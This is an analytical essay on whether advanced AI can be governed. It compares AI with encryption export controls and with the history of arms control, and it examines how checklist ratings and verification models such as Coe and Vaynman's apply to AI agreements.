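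Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created demand for encryption and made it harder to stop information from spreading. They also cite open-source software, which anyone can read and modify. The export rules were designed for finished products from identifiable manufacturers, and stopped working when loose groups of programmers around the world wrote software together. The armed forces also wanted change, because they hoped to save money by buying commercial software and needed it to be secure.

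### What the controls achieved

Although Diffie helped invent the technology and opposed the controls, he and Landau say the policy succeeded for forty of its fifty years, counting from the start of the Cold War. The National Research Council committee likewise found that the policy had noticeably slowed the use of encryption worldwide. American companies dominated the software market, few foreign companies built encryption into everyday products, and most people would not look for a separate encryption program.

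Critics pointed to a survey that had found 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996. When the committee read the brochures and manuals of some foreign ones, it found elementary mistakes, such as a British product accepting a one-character key. American products were not necessarily better. It is also hard to tell how much of the delay the controls caused, because few Americans used encryption either, although they were free to. The committee thought export rules and indifference to security had both contributed.

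The controls did much less to stop the users who most worried intelligence agencies. Major powers designed their own ciphers, some of them unbreakable in practice, and Vermeer notes that motivated users could still get strong encryption.

### What they cost

Nobody knows how much American companies lost in sales. Plausible estimates of the market affected ran from a few hundred million dollars a year to many tens of billions, and the committee could not narrow the range to within a factor of 100. A foreign customer who avoids American suppliers leaves no record of a lost sale. And if a company loses a contract for office software because the encryption is too weak, it is unclear whether to count the whole contract or only the value of the encryption. Kehl and colleagues cite a 1998 projection of $35 billion to $95 billion in losses over five years, which is subject to the same uncertainty.

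The damage export controls did to security is better documented. In the mid-1990s Netscape offered one version of its web browser for download and another, with much stronger encryption, in shops. Foreigners could download the first version, so it had to meet the export limit. Most American users also had this weaker version because downloading was easier. Even the FBI told the committee that export controls might well have slowed sales of encryption products in the United States.

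Some of the weakness outlived the rules by decades. Web servers and browsers kept "export-grade" modes for compatibility long after anyone needed them. *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack called Logjam, in which someone who can intercept traffic between a browser and a website makes them use this weak encryption and then breaks it. According to a presentation of the paper, 8.4% of the million most popular secure websites still supported one of the vulnerable modes in April 2015. Threatpost, a security news site, traced two other attacks from the same twelve months, FREAK and DROWN, to these leftover modes. Vermeer also cites flaws that researchers found in 2023 in a radio standard used by police and emergency services.

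### Why models might follow the same path

The first similarity between AI and encryption software is that both are easy to copy. A disk of encryption software looked like any other disk, as the National Research Council committee pointed out, and one copy taken abroad could be used to make any number of others. A trained model is also a file. The largest models need more storage than encryption software did, and much better hardware to run, but they are no easier to stop at a border.

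Knowledge of how to build the technology also spreads. The committee concluded that export controls could slow the spread of products but "cannot contain the diffusion of knowledge", because people can carry an algorithm across a border in their heads. AI researchers publish many of their methods and change employers, and people worldwide adapt open-weight models, much as programmers adapted open-source encryption.

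Pessimists also expect companies to turn against controls. The government mostly prevailed in disputes over encryption while it was the main customer. Once online shops and banks depended on encryption, software companies joined privacy campaigners and members of both parties in opposing the rules. AI companies already have a vast civilian market, so a government that restricts models would face a similar coalition from the start. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should avoid rules that set national security against economic strength, because economic strength is part of national security.

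Finally, permitted uses are hard to distinguish from forbidden ones. Diffie and Landau observe that a cipher good enough for a billion-dollar bank transfer is also good enough for a top-secret message. The government could not see what foreign customers would use encryption for, so it regulated key length instead. AI policy uses compute thresholds in a similar way. Key-length limits went out of date because faster computers made short keys useless to customers, whereas compute thresholds go out of date because better algorithms make the models below them more dangerous.

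### Suleyman's wider claim

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, bases his case on the history of technology in general rather than on encryption. In *The Coming Wave* (2023), written with Michael Bhaskar, he argues that useful technologies have nearly always become cheaper and spread, despite efforts by rulers, guilds or religious authorities to stop them. He considers nuclear weapons the main exception, but only a partial one. They are extremely expensive and difficult to build, and states have cooperated for decades to limit them, yet more states have acquired them and there have been near-disasters. He expects AI and synthetic biology to be harder to contain because they have so many uses and because companies and states compete to develop them.

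Suleyman still says that containment must somehow be made possible. His proposals include audits, treaties and using chokepoints such as chip production to gain time.

Suleyman's historical claim is probably right about the long run, but policymakers also need to know how long a technology takes to spread. Encryption looked like a technology under government control in 1985, but no longer did by 2000. If AI takes as long to spread as encryption did, policymakers would have decades to prepare. If it takes two years, his rule is much more alarming.

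### Where the comparison is weak

The largest difference between encryption and advanced AI is hardware. Bernstein invented a cipher as a student, and Zimmermann wrote PGP without a company behind him, but neither could have trained a frontier model that way. An early article from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described AI as a mixture of expensive hardware that stays where it is and cheap software that moves freely. The encryption precedent covers only the software. Vermeer also thinks parts of the nuclear model could suit AI systems that need scarce physical equipment, but recommends caution about aggressive controls if people can eventually build dangerous models on ordinary computers.

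Encryption is also mainly protective. Criminals use it to hide messages from the police, but far more often it keeps credit card numbers and medical records safe from criminals. The National Research Council gave this protection great weight when it favoured wider use of encryption. Vermeer judges that the national security risks of spreading encryption are probably smaller than those now discussed for AI. The risks and benefits of a model that could help someone engineer a virus would need to be weighed separately, and the answer might be different. Some AI capabilities resemble encryption in being protective, since a model that finds flaws in software helps the people repairing it as well as attackers.

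Someone who obtained a strong encryption program in the 1990s also had little need of a better one for years, whereas a stolen frontier model falls behind newer models within a year. A single leak therefore does less lasting damage to a lead in AI than it did to the NSA's advantage, though it could still cause serious harm if the stolen model is already dangerous.

The delay that encryption controls achieved may not support optimism about governing AI. Interception equipment has to decide in a fraction of a second whether a message is worth recording. Diffie and Landau explain that even weak encryption, applied to a few per cent of the world's messages, would have seriously obstructed this sorting. The NSA therefore benefited from slowing down ordinary users, even when determined ones got around the controls. A government that fears an AI-assisted terrorist attack gains almost nothing from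 slowing down ordinary users, because the threat comes from determined ones.

Delay might be more useful against a rival state, which needs AI throughout its economy and armed forces. But major powers were the most able to make their own ciphers. Optimists have to argue that restricting chips will hold such a rival back, even though export rules on encryption software did not.

### One published model

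Pessimists can accept that training needs scarce hardware and still say that this does little to settle whether advanced AI can be governed. Controls on training have to work on every capable developer, because if even one publishes its model's weights or has them stolen, everyone else can skip the expensive training.

This happened with a powerful model in July 2026, though by choice and not by theft. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and released its weights eleven days later. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that independent measures put the model within one generation of the American frontier. Sharma argues that Chinese companies give models away to make customers dependent on the services they sell with the models. If so, a developer can have strong commercial reasons to publish its weights, just as foreign software companies had reasons to sell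 the encryption that Americans could not.

The argument is strong against any regime that leaves out a capable developer, and weaker against one that includes them all. Only a few companies can train a model like Kimi K3, whereas thousands of programmers could have written something like PGP. Governments could in principle agree on what those companies may publish and how they must guard what they don't, but rivals would have to agree more fully than governments ever did on encryption controls. Even American allies had different policies, and when the European Union decided to free encryption exports in 2000, that led Washington to loosen its own rules again within weeks.

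### Export controls on models in 2025 and 2026

The United States has since applied export controls to AI models themselves. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering advanced chips and the weights of certain closed models, which developers keep private. *The Open Weight Paradox* criticises the rule's broad exemption for published weights, which left most open development outside the controls. A developer could avoid the controls by publishing its model's weights for anyone to use. The exemption resembles the one that let Karn export his book but not his disk.

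A defender of the exemption could reply that controlling weights after publication is pointless, and that controlling publication raises the question the courts left open in Bernstein's case. Fletcher's reasoning might protect model weights less than it protected Bernstein's cipher. She stressed that people write source code for others to read, and distinguished it from the machine code that computers run. Weights are long lists of numbers that nobody can read in that way.

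Americans were already arguing about whether to regulate open models when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. Some worried that China would misuse American models, while others defended openness for the sake of innovation and democracy. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* argues against restrictions. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) also recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and keeping a mix of open and private models so that defensive tools can spread. It responds to a critic who thinks open-weight models discourage companies from investing in frontier models.

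The other side has a narrower case than it did for encryption. A separate article in Just Security says that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose real costs and can buy time, but are unlikely to determine who leads in AI when open-weight models spread innovation so widely. The National Research Council similarly found that controls slow the spread of products but don't contain knowledge.

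In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and put export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable models. *The Crypto Wars Are Back*, by the security company Corgea, reports that the order cut off access to the models for every foreign national, including some of Anthropic's own employees, and that the department lifted it three weeks later after an outcry. ISACA, an association of security and audit professionals, also compares the order with the old encryption rules in *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability*, but cautions that the government had not published the order and that some of the facts were in dispute.

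Both optimists and pessimists can cite this episode. Anthropic ran the models on machines it controlled, so it could cut off users abroad, which nobody could have done with PGP. This made the order enforceable in a way that most encryption controls were not. But the order also sent customers elsewhere. Lawfare describes a loss of trust that outlasted the order and quotes a Japanese lab that advertised its own model as offering "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

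## Scoring several technologies on a checklist

Nuclear weapons and encryption each resemble AI in some ways, so each camp can answer the other's precedent with its own. Some researchers try to avoid this stalemate by scoring several technologies on the same checklist.

Three studies published between 2022 and 2024 score several technologies on something like a checklist. They use different cases and conditions, and none includes a formula for turning the ratings into a verdict. Readers have to supply their own, often without noticing, and the verdict can depend on which formula they use.

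### Four technologies and four traits

Vermeer compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Influential people had already proposed that AI governance borrow from the governance of these four, and the technologies differ enough to offer different lessons. He rated each on four traits.

| Trait | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering (around 1975) |
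|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Dual use | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to competing in development | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Controllable physical assets | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer gives no weights or totals, and counting the yes answers would make little sense. High barriers and controllable assets make control easier, while dual use makes it harder. Serious risks give governments a reason to act but also make failure more harmful.

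He regards the governance of nuclear technology and the internet as mostly successful and that of encryption as a cautionary tale. The internet's governance succeeded in a different way, though. The US government paid for the early research and then handed the technical standards to private bodies, one of which later refused a government request to change the standards to make lawful surveillance easier. This is a good example of public-private partnership, but it is little evidence about whether governments can set limits on a technology and get them followed.

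Efforts to govern genetic engineering have both succeeded and failed. In the early 1970s biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared that modified microbes might cause cancer. Researchers voluntarily paused the riskiest experiments. In 1975 about 140 scientists, lawyers, journalists and officials met at Asilomar in California and agreed on restrictions under which the work could resume. But in 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the first babies with edited genomes, despite his government's rules and public warnings from other scientists. A court sentenced him to three years in prison.

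The table cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Both kinds of work involved physical things that regulators could control, such as cell cultures or human patients. Vermeer instead argues that norms were harder to agree on for gene editing because more people had a stake in it, commercial interests were stronger, and it raised ethical questions, which are harder to settle than technical ones about safety. He calls such agreement critical to success, but it is not one of the four traits.

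Vermeer bases his suggestions for AI on combinations of traits. The nuclear model may suit AI that poses serious risks and requires scarce equipment, and the internet model may suit AI with minimal risks. For AI that is dangerous but easy to build, he suggests something closer to Asilomar, with trusted scientific bodies helping researchers agree on rules.

### Weapons that states tried to control

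Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth surveyed a much longer record for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Their report, *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), covers dozens of attempts to restrict weapons, from ancient prohibitions to modern treaties, and builds on two earlier checklists. Sean Watts used six criteria, including whether military hospitals could treat the wounds a weapon caused. Rebecca Crootof, who studied only outright bans, used eight. Both concluded that a weapon's effectiveness is probably the most important factor.

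Scharre and Lamberth sort the conditions into desirability and feasibility. Desirability is how much states want a limit. States weigh a weapon's military value, the most important factor, against its "perceived horribleness", which includes cruelty, harm to civilians and the risk of instability. Feasibility depends on whether states can set a clear limit, comply with it, tell whether others are complying, and secure agreement from all the necessary parties.

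Nuclear weapons are more horrible than chemical ones but far more useful, and states have kept them. Most states have given up chemical weapons, even though the mere threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in clumsy protective gear. States also wanted the early twentieth-century limits on submarines and bombing, but these failed because they allowed the weapons against some targets and not others, which navies and air forces found impractical in war. Complete bans, such as the one on lasers designed to blind people permanently, have done better.

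These findings imply that strength in one part of feasibility can make up for weakness in another. The treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles had very complicated rules, but they needed only two parties and applied in peacetime. Desirability and feasibility seem less able to make up for each other, since the desire to limit submarine warfare did not make the rules workable.

CNAS scores AI as a whole poorly because the technology is general-purpose, many actors can obtain it, and its software is hard to observe from outside. A promise of "no AI" would be like a promise of "no industrialization" in the late nineteenth century. But states restricted some products of industrial chemistry, such as exploding bullets, and they might restrict particular military uses of AI in the same way. An analyst who rates "AI" and one who rates "AI in nuclear command systems" could therefore reach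 opposite verdicts from the same checklist.

The ratings can also change. In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) discuss the traits that make AI hard to control and steps governments could take now to make later agreements more likely.

### Five agreements and their breaches

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five agreements and institutions rather than technologies. It describes each one's purpose, its powers, how its members run it and what happened when someone appeared to break its rules.

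Three of the five rely on inspections:

- The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities and reports violations to the UN Security Council.
- The START treaties let the United States and Russia inspect each other's nuclear forces as they reduced them.
- The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can inspect a suspected violator at 12 hours' notice, and the state cannot refuse.

The other two have no inspectors. Members of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods to put under export control, but each state decides how to apply the lists. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which opened for signature in 1972, bans biological weapons and relies on members to report on themselves.

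Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is "essential" and that its absence undermined the BWC. Their cases support a weaker conclusion. Inspections did not stop Syria from using chemical weapons after it joined the ban, and Russia halted START inspections in 2022. An Iranian opposition group, rather than inspectors, exposed Iran's secret nuclear programme in 2002. Inspections might still have prevented many other violations, but finding out would require measuring how much each agreement restrained its members, which the study does not attempt.

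### Four ways to combine the ratings

Suppose an analyst rates frontier AI on five conditions, each from 0 (very unfavourable) to 1 (very favourable). The numbers in this example are invented.

- Input concentration: 0.8, because few companies make the chips.
- Agreed danger: 0.6, because many governments see a serious risk but some do not.
- Verifiability: 0.3, because outsiders can see a data centre but not what it computes.
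- Low forgone benefit: 0.2, because limits on AI would mean giving up a lot of valuable uses.
- Few actors: 0.7, because only a handful of developers work at the frontier.

The analyst could use additive scoring, which adds up the favourable conditions so that strength in one offsets weakness in another. A plain average gives the conditions equal weight, while a weighted average lets some count for more. The analyst could instead take the lowest rating as the result, on the principle that a technology is only as governable as its weakest condition allows, or multiply the ratings.

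| Rule | Calculation | Result | Can a strength offset a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Sum of 2.6, divided by 5 | 0.52 | Yes, at the same rate for every condition |
| Weighted towards supply | 0.4 on concentration, 0.3 on few actors, 0.1 on each of the rest | 0.64 | Yes, at rates set by the weights |
| Weighted towards benefit and checking | 0.4 on forgone benefit, 0.3 on verifiability, 0.1 on each of the rest | 0.38 | Yes, at rates set by the weights |
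| Weakest link | Lowest of the five | 0.2 | No |
| Product | 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.7 | About 0.02 | In part, but nothing offsets a zero |

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about governability, as the two weighted averages show. An analyst who gives most weight to chips and the number of developers gets 0.64, which looks like the optimistic verdict, while one who gives most weight to commercial value and verification gets 0.38. Each set of weights implies a strong claim about trade-offs. With the weights that favour supply, for example, a 0.1 gain in concentration offsets a 0.4 loss in verifiability.

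The product looks far more pessimistic than the others, partly because it shrinks as the list grows. Five ratings of 0.8, for example, have a product of only 0.33. The product is easiest to interpret if each rating is the probability that a condition holds and success requires all five. If the conditions are independent, the product here, about 0.02, is the chance that all five hold. If they tend to hold together, the chance is higher, but it can't exceed 0.2, the probability of the least likely condition.

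The choice of rule also affects rankings. Frontier AI would rank slightly ahead of a hypothetical technology that rates 0.5 on everything under the plain average, at 0.52 against 0.50, but behind it under both the weakest link and the product.

The choice between the average and the weakest link also affects policy advice. If governments made chip production as concentrated as possible, raising that rating to 1, the plain average would rise to 0.56. The weakest link would stay at 0.2, because concentration doesn't reduce the benefits that countries would have to give up. Someone who judges by the weakest link would therefore think chip controls address the wrong problem.

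### The case for adding

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes found that crude additive scores predict surprisingly well. He compared expert judgement with two ways of adding up the same information, one using weights fitted to past data and the other using equal weights. In one study, a university admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with how the faculty later judged the students, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. An equal-weight sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48.

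Equal weights beat the average human judge in all five data sets he compared. For four of them he also had results for fitted weights on new cases, and equal weights did better in three. The exception had 861 psychiatric patients, far more than the other three had.

*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) describes Dawes's example of scoring couples by how often they have sex minus how often they fight. The score was positive for 28 of 30 happy couples and negative for all 12 unhappy ones.

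Dawes reports that weights fitted to data don't reliably beat equal weights until there are 15 or 20 observations for each condition. A governability checklist of five conditions would therefore need 75 to 100 past technologies with known outcomes, which is more than any of the three studies covers. Nobody can claim to have measured how much verification matters compared with commercial value, so equal weights are a reasonable default.

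Checklists can also help people who disagree about priorities. In the 1970s, the Denver police wanted a bullet better at stopping an attacker, while civil liberties groups objected that such a bullet would cause worse injuries. Researchers asked ballistics experts to rate the available bullets on stopping power, severity of injury and danger to bystanders, then weighted the three criteria equally because the parties could not agree on other weights. They found a bullet better than the existing one in all three respects, and the city adopted it.

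Dawes's method is good at ranking a set of options, such as applicants or bullets, but a government considering an AI treaty needs to know whether the treaty would work. Learning that AI is easier to govern than encryption but harder than nuclear weapons may not settle that.

The weights also matter more when conditions are negatively correlated. If two conditions are uncorrelated, a score that doubles the weight of one has a correlation of 0.80 with a score that doubles the weight of the other. If the conditions have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the scores falls to 0.50. Negative correlations are probably common in technology control, because the same power can make a technology both dangerous and valuable. Nuclear weapons rate high on agreed danger and low on how easily states can do without them, and advanced AI may too.

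Dawes also responds to the objection that conditions interact. In one experiment, people estimated the value of ellipses that differed in size, shape and greyness. The true formula multiplied these features in pairs and added the results. An equal-weight sum of the features still correlated 0.97 with the true values. But under the true formula, an ellipse that scored zero on one feature could still be valuable because of the other two. The experiment shows that adding can approximate some interactions, but not that it works when one missing condition is enough to cause failure.

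### The case for necessary conditions

A necessary condition is one without which success does not occur, however favourable the other conditions are. The political scientist Gary Goertz has done much to explain how this differs from additive scoring. In *A Tale of Two Cultures*, Mahoney and Goertz (2006) observe that researchers who use statistics usually estimate how much each factor changes an outcome on average. Researchers who study a few cases closely are more likely to ask whether the outcome would have happened at all without a particular factor, which they express as "no X, no Y".

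The two kinds of claim need different tests. To test whether verification is necessary, a researcher checks whether every successful agreement had it. Failed agreements with inspectors don't refute the claim, because a necessary condition may not be sufficient. But one clear success without verification would refute the claim that it is strictly necessary, however many other cases fit. The same case would barely change an average across many cases.

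Several plausible conditions fail this test. The counterexamples below all come from the CNAS survey.

| Proposed necessary condition | A success without it | A weaker claim that survives |
|---|---|---|
| A legally binding agreement | The Australia Group, an informal arrangement to limit exports useful for chemical and biological weapons | States need a shared understanding of the limit |
| Simple rules | American and Soviet missile treaties | Rules must be simple if they apply in wartime or to many states |
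| Little military value | Restraint in using chemical weapons | The weapon must not be decisive |
| Formal inspections | The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) agreements of the 1970s, which both sides checked by satellite | States need some way to observe one another |

The last row matters most for AI because doubts about inspecting software are central to the pessimistic verdict. The history of arms control does not show that an agreement without inspectors must fail. A harder question is whether an agreement can succeed when nobody can observe compliance, and the BWC is an obvious case to examine.

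### A ban without inspectors

The BWC has 187 members and a three-person support office. Members are supposed to report each year on their laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease, but no formal process exists for checking their reports. In 2001 the United States rejected a proposed verification protocol, objecting in part that a cheat could still hide work at undeclared sites. Wasil and colleagues also cite concern about commercial secrets.

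The Soviet Union had by then shown how much a member could hide. Its Biopreparat programme ran from 1973 to 1991, employed more than 50,000 people, produced anthrax and smallpox in enormous quantities, and prepared some of it for delivery by intercontinental missile. Western intelligence agencies learned the programme's scale only from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

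Wasil and colleagues treat the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) as a failure caused by the lack of verification. CNAS counts it among the most successful arms control agreements, while acknowledging that it has had violators. They agree about what happened but disagree about whether to call it a success. If it was one, it refutes the claim that verification is necessary; otherwise, it is one more case that fits the claim.

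The CNAS judgement seems reasonable for most purposes, because an agreement can do a lot of good even if one member cheats. It is less reassuring for frontier AI, because only a few actors can build the most capable models and a secret programme by one of them could defeat the purpose of the agreement.

CNAS also gives a reason why biological weapons might need less verification than AI. States hold back either because they consider a weapon unacceptable or because they expect their enemies to respond in kind, and they need to monitor each other mainly in the second case. The BWC could draw on an ancient taboo against poison. AI has no such taboo and has great economic and military value, so a state would probably limit its own AI only if its rivals did the same. Verification may therefore be close to necessary for an AI agreement even if it was not for the BWC.

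A few counterexamples also can't refute a claim that one thing makes another more likely. Barbara Geddes criticised Theda Skocpol's theory of the causes of social revolutions, but the political scientist Sekhon points out that Geddes's own data support the relationship Skocpol proposed, if it is read as a tendency rather than a rule without exceptions. Similarly, a condition that nearly all successful agreements share deserves attention even if a few succeeded without it.

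### When one thing can stand in for another

Many conditions that look necessary are only one of several ways to meet a broader need. The SALT agreements and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences had no inspectors, but each side could count the other's launchers from space and said openly that it would. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification provision, perhaps because its members expected to notice if someone built a battleship. In these cases, intelligence gathering took the place of inspections. Mahoney and Goertz describe a similar pattern in which different combinations of factors can produce the same outcome, so a factor that is essential to one combination may be absent from another.

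Scorers can allow for this by rating the best available substitute for each condition before they look for the weakest link. In the invented example, verifiability scored 0.3. If intelligence agencies could monitor AI projects well enough to raise that to 0.6, the average would rise from 0.52 to 0.58 and the product would double to 0.04. The weakest link would still be the 0.2 score for the benefits that countries would have to forgo.

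Negotiators may be able to find a substitute there too. Like the IAEA, the OPCW helps members with peaceful uses of the technology it restricts, so they give up less by joining. If a similar offer raised the rating for forgone benefit to 0.5, the weakest link would also rise to 0.5.

There are fewer good substitutes for inspecting AI software than there were for inspecting missiles or battleships. CNAS points out that a "smart" bomb can look exactly like a "dumb" one, and that a state could update a weapon's software as soon as inspectors left. One of its suggestions is to regulate something visible instead, for example by banning all small armed drones, not just those that choose their own targets. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missile because observers could not easily tell which ones carried nuclear warheads. Such broad bans also make states give up weapons that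 nobody objected to, so they rate better on verifiability but worse on forgone benefit.

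## Models and datasets on how conditions interact

Inspections, like broad bans, bring two conditions on a checklist into conflict. The more an inspector sees, the harder it is to cheat, but the more a rival learns about what to attack or copy. Political scientists have studied this conflict with a formal model and a dataset of military technologies. Their work contains perhaps the most rigorous argument for pessimism about AI, but also identifies circumstances in which enemies have agreed on limits.

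### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse arms control because inspectors checking for compliance would also learn secrets that could help their own side in a war. Two rivals could save money by skipping an arms race and settling their disputes as they would have after it. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state can prove its honesty by allowing inspections, so this fear cannot be the whole explanation.

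In their model, one state monitors another. In each period, the monitoring state either offers the other a share of what they are disputing or takes a costly action against it, such as attacking, imposing sanctions or building up its own arms. The other state accepts or rejects the offer and may then secretly invest in arms. If the investment succeeds, the monitoring state finds out. If it fails, the monitoring state may or may not detect the attempt, and the other state can try again. Under an arms control deal, the monitoring state makes more generous offers as long as it sees no sign of arming.

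Suppose first that there are no inspectors, and the monitoring state relies on its own spies and satellites. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal of this sort, which they call a closed deal, is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

and that it is always possible if this holds. The symbols mean:

- δ (the discount factor): how much a benefit in the next period is worth compared with the same benefit now.
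- λ: the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds within one period.
- τ: the chance that the monitoring state detects an attempt that has not succeeded.
- S: the surplus, or how much better off the two states are in total with a deal than without one.
- W: what the cheat can expect once it has the new arms.
- V: what the cheat can expect if the deal collapses before it has them.
- k: the cost of one attempt.

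The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from arming minus the cost of trying. The left side is the most that a state can expect to lose by cheating. The monitoring state can offer up to the whole surplus as a reward for compliance, and it withdraws the reward if an attempt to arm succeeds and becomes known, or if its spies detect a failed attempt.

In an invented example, the discount factor is 0.9, the cost of arming is 0.1, the surplus is 1 and the gain from arming (W − V) is 3. If an attempt has a 0.2 chance of success per period, the temptation is 0.9 × 0.2 × 3 − 0.1, or 0.44. The expected loss is 0.18 + 0.72τ, where τ is the chance of detection. For the loss to match the temptation, τ must be at least 0.26 / 0.72, or about 0.36. If the chance of success rises to 0.25 with the other inputs unchanged, τ must be at least about 0.52.

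The next table repeats the calculation for a smaller and a larger gain.

| Gain from arming | Detection needed if arming succeeds with chance 0.2 | Detection needed if arming succeeds with chance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.85 |

The same increase in the speed of arming raises the detection requirement by 0.07 when the gain is 2 and by 0.24 when the gain is 4. An additive checklist would deduct the same number of points for speed in both cases. People who disagree about how decisive a lead in AI would be should therefore disagree about how much monitoring an agreement needs, even if they agree about how fast a cheater could arm.

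Detection also has to come in time. With a gain of 3, even certain detection is not enough once the chance of success passes about 0.37, because the cheater is too likely to finish before the other side can respond. Coe and Vaynman exclude such cases by assuming that periods are short and that arming rarely succeeds within one. This assumption suits battleships, which took years to build, but it may suit AI less well because a training run takes weeks or months.

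An agreement on AI would probably have to restrain both sides. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman extend the model to two states that can both arm, and find that the same surplus must outweigh both states' temptation to arm. With the first set of numbers, each state would need a 97% chance of detecting the other's attempts. If the surplus doubled because both states saved the cost of competing, the required chance would fall back to 36%.

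### How far a state can open up

If spies and satellites cannot monitor a state well enough, that state can help by admitting inspectors, allowing flights over its territory or reporting on its activities. Coe and Vaynman call a deal that relies on such help an open deal. It needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state, given what it learns, would rather attack or outbuild its rival than keep the deal. An open deal is possible only if some level of openness meets both conditions.

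Suppose the ceiling is a detection chance of 0.45. When arming succeeds with a chance of 0.2, any level of openness between 0.36 and 0.45 will do. When the chance is 0.25, the floor of 0.52 is above the ceiling, and no agreement is possible. (This example uses the floors from the closed deal and holds the ceiling fixed. In the full model, faster arming also lowers the ceiling, because the monitored state has more to gain from expelling the inspectors and arming openly.)

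A larger benefit from agreement could save the deal. If the surplus rose from 1 to 1.5, the floor would fall from 0.52 to about 0.23. Strength in one condition can therefore make up for weakness in another, as in additive scoring, but only while some level of openness is still workable. If none is, a small improvement in one condition may achieve nothing.

The minimum access inspectors need depends largely on the technology. They need more access to find something that is small, quick to make, spread over many sites or similar to a civilian product. The maximum access a state will allow depends more on what else inspectors would see. A state with a free press, whose relevant sites belong to civilian companies, has less to hide than one whose army runs such sites and also protects the ruler.

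Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspectors could learn only whether a state was cheating, some level of openness would always be enough for an agreement, however great the temptation to cheat. Research on how to hide irrelevant secrets from inspectors could therefore help an agreement as much as research on how to catch more cheating.

### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, although it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still kept obstructing inspectors. The United States was trying to bring down Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed its own people in inspection teams. Inspectors wanted to see Saddam's palaces because they were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office responsible for concealing weapons also handled his personal security. In captured recordings,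 Iraqi officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and the 2003 war would not have happened. The recordings are good evidence of why Iraq obstructed the inspectors. The claim about the war is less certain, because it also depends on whether American leaders would have settled for disarmament with Saddam still in power.

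Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but never agreed on limits for armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, usually in the open, and the British Admiralty thought inspections to count them were "clearly unnecessary". Aircraft were different because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have dealt with this, as Allied supervisors had in Germany in the 1920s. But British officials feared that inspections at home would reveal how low their military stocks were. France might then have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it. The United States worried that Japan would learn about its defences in the Philippines.

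The 1987 INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can loosen the constraint. These missiles travelled on mobile launchers, which satellites could easily miss. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators later settled on much narrower access. Inspectors would watch one missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type, without revealing the design of the others. Soviet political leaders had also decided that their generals' secrecy mostly hid waste and incompetence.

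According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries. That figure shows the problem arose in some very large arms races, but not how much of the spending it caused. The documents are more persuasive because they show officials weighing the trade-off while deciding what to accept.

### Distinguishability and integration

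Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, later studied which technologies make the trade-off worse. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), they argue that calling a technology "dual-use" explains little, because almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology. They use two narrower concepts instead.

The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. It depends on the two versions' physical appearance, whether they come from different production processes, where and how states deploy them, and how quickly an owner can convert one into the other. The second is integration, or how widely a technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be highly integrated. Inspectors need to see more when distinguishability is low, and each visit reveals more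 about other things when integration is high.

Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms in the modern era. Some changed so much over time that Vaynman and Volpe counted them more than once, which gives 29 episodes. They rated each episode high or low on both features and examined what happened when states tried to agree on limits.

| Military and civilian uses | Integration | Episodes | Examples | What happened |
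|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | Long-range rockets from 1970, space technology before 1970 | Agreements, with several ways to check compliance |
| Hard to distinguish | High | 5 | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology from 1970 | No agreements except the BWC |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | Nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements in three episodes, with narrow rules or intrusive inspections |
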